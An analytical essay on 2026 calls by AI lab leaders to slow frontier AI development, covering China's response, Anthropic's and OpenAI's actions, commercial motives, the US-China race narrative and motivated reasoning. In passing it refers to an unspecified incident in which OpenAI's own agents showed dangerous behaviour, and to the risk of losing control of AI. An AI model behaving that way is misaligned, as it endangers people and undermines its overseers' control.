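His low estimate of China's willingness to pause is also open to question. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflected geopolitics and could change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. On 8 December, when a reporter asked about Amodei's proposal, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning neither accepted nor rejected a pause. The News International quotes her as calling for a global framework and measures to prevent AI "from getting out of control".

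Whether China would agree to a pacing deal depends heavily on what the United States offers. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Democracies would be offering something close to that if they slowed only as far as their lead allowed while denying China chips. If China refused, Amodei would learn very little about whether it would accept a deal on equal terms.

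### How many other leaders changed their minds

Amodei published his September essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday the 12th. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Musk and Hassabis had changed their minds less than these replies might suggest. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and had favoured slowing down for years without slowing his company. Hassabis had long wanted international oversight. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, to test frontier models.

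Altman's view changed more. He wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had promised to support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. It had the most direct evidence of danger because the agents were its own.

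Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had heard about the same incident but did not draw the same conclusion. Huamani quotes Zuckerberg as saying that every lab already had the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, partly because it would be liable for any harm. Huang thought market forces made new laws unnecessary. Nvidia sells more chips when labs train more models, so he had a financial interest in that view.

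Many of the labs' employees had spoken up before their bosses did. In July they published an open letter that, according to the think tank IFP, asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed. Amodei linked to the letter in his essay and borrowed its phrase. Shultz also notes that the essay came four days after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, posted widely shared warnings that AI was accelerating dangerously. Labs compete hard for researchers, so their leaders may have been responding to their staff as well as to the evidence.

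### What the companies did next

Musk's three words did not commit his company to anything specific, and Zuckerberg had made no promises. Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, which released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn. OpenAI signed agreements that gave outside evaluators less access than Altman had pledged. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

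Anthropic did the most. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, a delay that could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also put off the main training run of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

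Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". It equals about a fifth of Pimpale's seven-month American lead, which is a lot for one company to give up. The 14-day wait is a much weaker brake. Suppose Anthropic produced a better AI research assistant every 90 days, and its research stopped completely during each wait. Each cycle would then take 104 days. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the wait would reduce that to

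2 × 90 ÷ 104 ≈ 1.7 times the old pace.

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

### Whether money explains the timing

Anthropic had good commercial reasons to call for a slowdown in September. It was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic would keep its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He notes that Amodei wants governments to require testing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

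Lab leaders also faced political pressure. Congressional elections were 51 days away, voters were alarmed, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought choosing safety over growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

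In January, critics were already accusing Anthropic of using fear to hold back competitors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Amodei still thought substantial slowing was untenable then, so the accusation predates the change of mind it is supposed to explain. Anthropic's market position and the evidence about AI both changed between January and September, and either could help explain his shift.

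Sacks's dare is a fair test, and Anthropic has partly passed it. It delayed a training run on its own eleven days after going public, when its new shareholders would presumably have preferred good news. A cynic can answer that the delay was short and that Anthropic announced it only after it had the investors' money. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's share sale is harder to interpret. He gave up a chance to raise a lot of money, but OpenAI is losing business customers to a competitor and may have wanted to wait anyway.

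Self-interest and concern about safety can both lead a lab to slow down. Singer says slowing down is in the companies' "enlightened self-interest" because they would learn more about the technology and its dangers before going further. A disaster caused by any one lab would also probably bring harsh regulation for all of them. But a leader who slows down to avoid regulation has an incentive to speed up again once the public stops worrying.

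### How companies have used the race with China

Much of Amodei's argument depends on a rivalry that people have long used as a political tool. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article. The article begins with the AI plan China announced in 2017. Since then, people have used the race to argue for very different things.

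| When | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman | Billions of dollars of government money for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg | No rules that would restrict innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2019 to 2024 | Palantir and Scale AI, two military contractors | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| 2022 to 2024 | The Biden administration, with Amodei's support | Strict controls on selling chips to China |
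| 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| From 2025 | Nvidia and Sacks | Looser controls on selling chips abroad |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules |

The AI industry as a whole has drawn many conclusions from the race, and some contradict each other. For example, the race has served as an argument both for denying China American chips and for selling them, so it does little to show which policy is right. This differs from ordinary excuse-making, in which an executive would usually keep one conclusion and change the reasons for it.

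This doesn't prove that any particular person argued in bad faith. Different people made these arguments, and they can honestly disagree about whether China would gain more from buying American chips or from having to make its own. According to the article, some of them are true believers. It is more revealing to follow one company over time, and Meta's conclusion throughout has been that it should decide for itself. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions would make America fall behind China. In 2025 a group that Meta funds ran advertisements with a similar message while opposing state AI laws. When other leaders called for a slowdown in 2026, Zuckerberg argued that liability already made the labs careful.

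OpenAI's record is more mixed. One of the American officials whom Altman warned in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the policy requests it sent the Trump administration in 2025. A year later, Altman said that competitive pressure can't justify recklessness, which was a real departure from that earlier messaging, at least in words.

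Amodei has been the most consistent. He has wanted democracies to lead and to restrict China's access to chips since at least 2024, under both Biden and Trump. In May 2026, Anthropic again wrote that democracies "must lead". ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes this consistency, accusing the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The contrary evidence includes China's main AI strategy, AI+, which doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power for a single large effort, which it would need to do to build AGI on an American scale.

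This should make Amodei less confident that Beijing is racing, but it addresses only part of his worry. DeepSeek wants to build AGI regardless of national strategy, and the government could take control of a successful Chinese system that someone else built.

### The physicist who left

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he thought the Allies could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb only by having their own. He left once he knew that Germany had given up on building one. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he described why almost everybody else stayed.

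The most common reason was curiosity. Many scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat that the project should have stopped but were afraid for their careers. Rotblat thought most were not troubled by the question and happy to leave it to others. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder than in the period after Germany surrendered.

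These scientists kept working for different reasons, and they were not necessarily mistaken. Those who stayed out of curiosity had probably been curious from the start, so the news about Germany was irrelevant to them. Those who stayed to end the war with Japan had a new reason, but a serious one, since Japan was still fighting. Those who worried about their careers had no argument for finishing the bomb. An outsider who saw only that they all kept working could not have known which reason each of them had.

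The AI labs have also acquired new reasons to continue since their founders first worried about Google. They now have shareholders, customers, thousands of employees and data centres to pay for. Their situation also differs from the Manhattan Project's, because Germany had no real bomb project by 1944, while the labs' competitors exist and release new models every few weeks. American leaders who fear China would lose their reason for racing as suddenly as Rotblat did only if they discovered that China wasn't trying to build AGI or couldn't use AGI to dominate anyone. Spies could establish that Germany had given up, but nobody can prove in advance what superintelligence will be unable to do. AGI might also cure diseases, which gives its builders a reason to continue that the bomb's makers did not have.

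A chief executive also has more choices than Rotblat had. Amodei can slow a leading lab and argue publicly for others to do the same. Rotblat could only leave, and the project finished the bomb without him, so his closest parallel today is a researcher who resigns.

### What motivated reasoning would look like here

In "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer, and give up the conclusion if the case is too weak. Their wishes influence which memories they search and which standards they apply, but they don't notice this, so they feel objective. A lab leader can therefore be sincere, well informed and careful, and still reason towards the answer that suits the company.

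In an experiment she had published three years earlier, people read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article gave no reason to worry, showed no such difference. Everyone had read the same evidence, so the women who consumed a lot were probably harder to convince because they had something to lose.

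One can compare the six chief executives with people who have the same evidence and less at stake. METR's staff don't depend on Anthropic's share price, and they found acceleration even though they had not expected to find much. This suggests that Amodei's belief in the acceleration isn't wishful. The employees who signed the July letter had something to lose from a slowdown, since many lab employees own shares in their companies. But they asked only for the tools to slow down, and they would lose nothing until somebody used them.

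The comparison is less favourable on China. Several researchers who specialise in China, including those behind the history of the race narrative, doubt that its government is racing to AGI, while American lab leaders mostly talk as if it were. The researchers have less money at stake and know more about China. But they know less about what the next models will be able to do, and academics who have defended a view for years also have reasons to keep it.

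Another sign of motivated reasoning is using a stricter standard for unwelcome evidence. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before governments did more than pass limited rules on AI. But when he doubted in the same essay that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, he accepted an unproved possibility as enough, because the stakes were too high to take a risk. Both standards favoured building AI quickly. He would have had less reason to fear losing the race if he had asked for concrete evidence that AI could find submarines, and he would have had a reason to slow down eight months earlier if he had treated an unproved chance of losing control of AI as too dangerous to accept.

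His partial defence was that regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires, and forces people to obey even though they may be right to doubt the danger. But most of that is also true of export controls, which he supported. This difference in standards is the best evidence in his essays that his conclusion was influencing how he weighed the arguments. It isn't proof, and in September he acted on the evidence of danger once he had it.

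In January Amodei described what kind of evidence about AI would justify stronger action, so readers could check in September whether he had kept to it. He could make his view on China testable in the same way by explaining what he would need to learn about submarines, drones or Beijing's plans before he would accept democracies slowing down by more than their lead.
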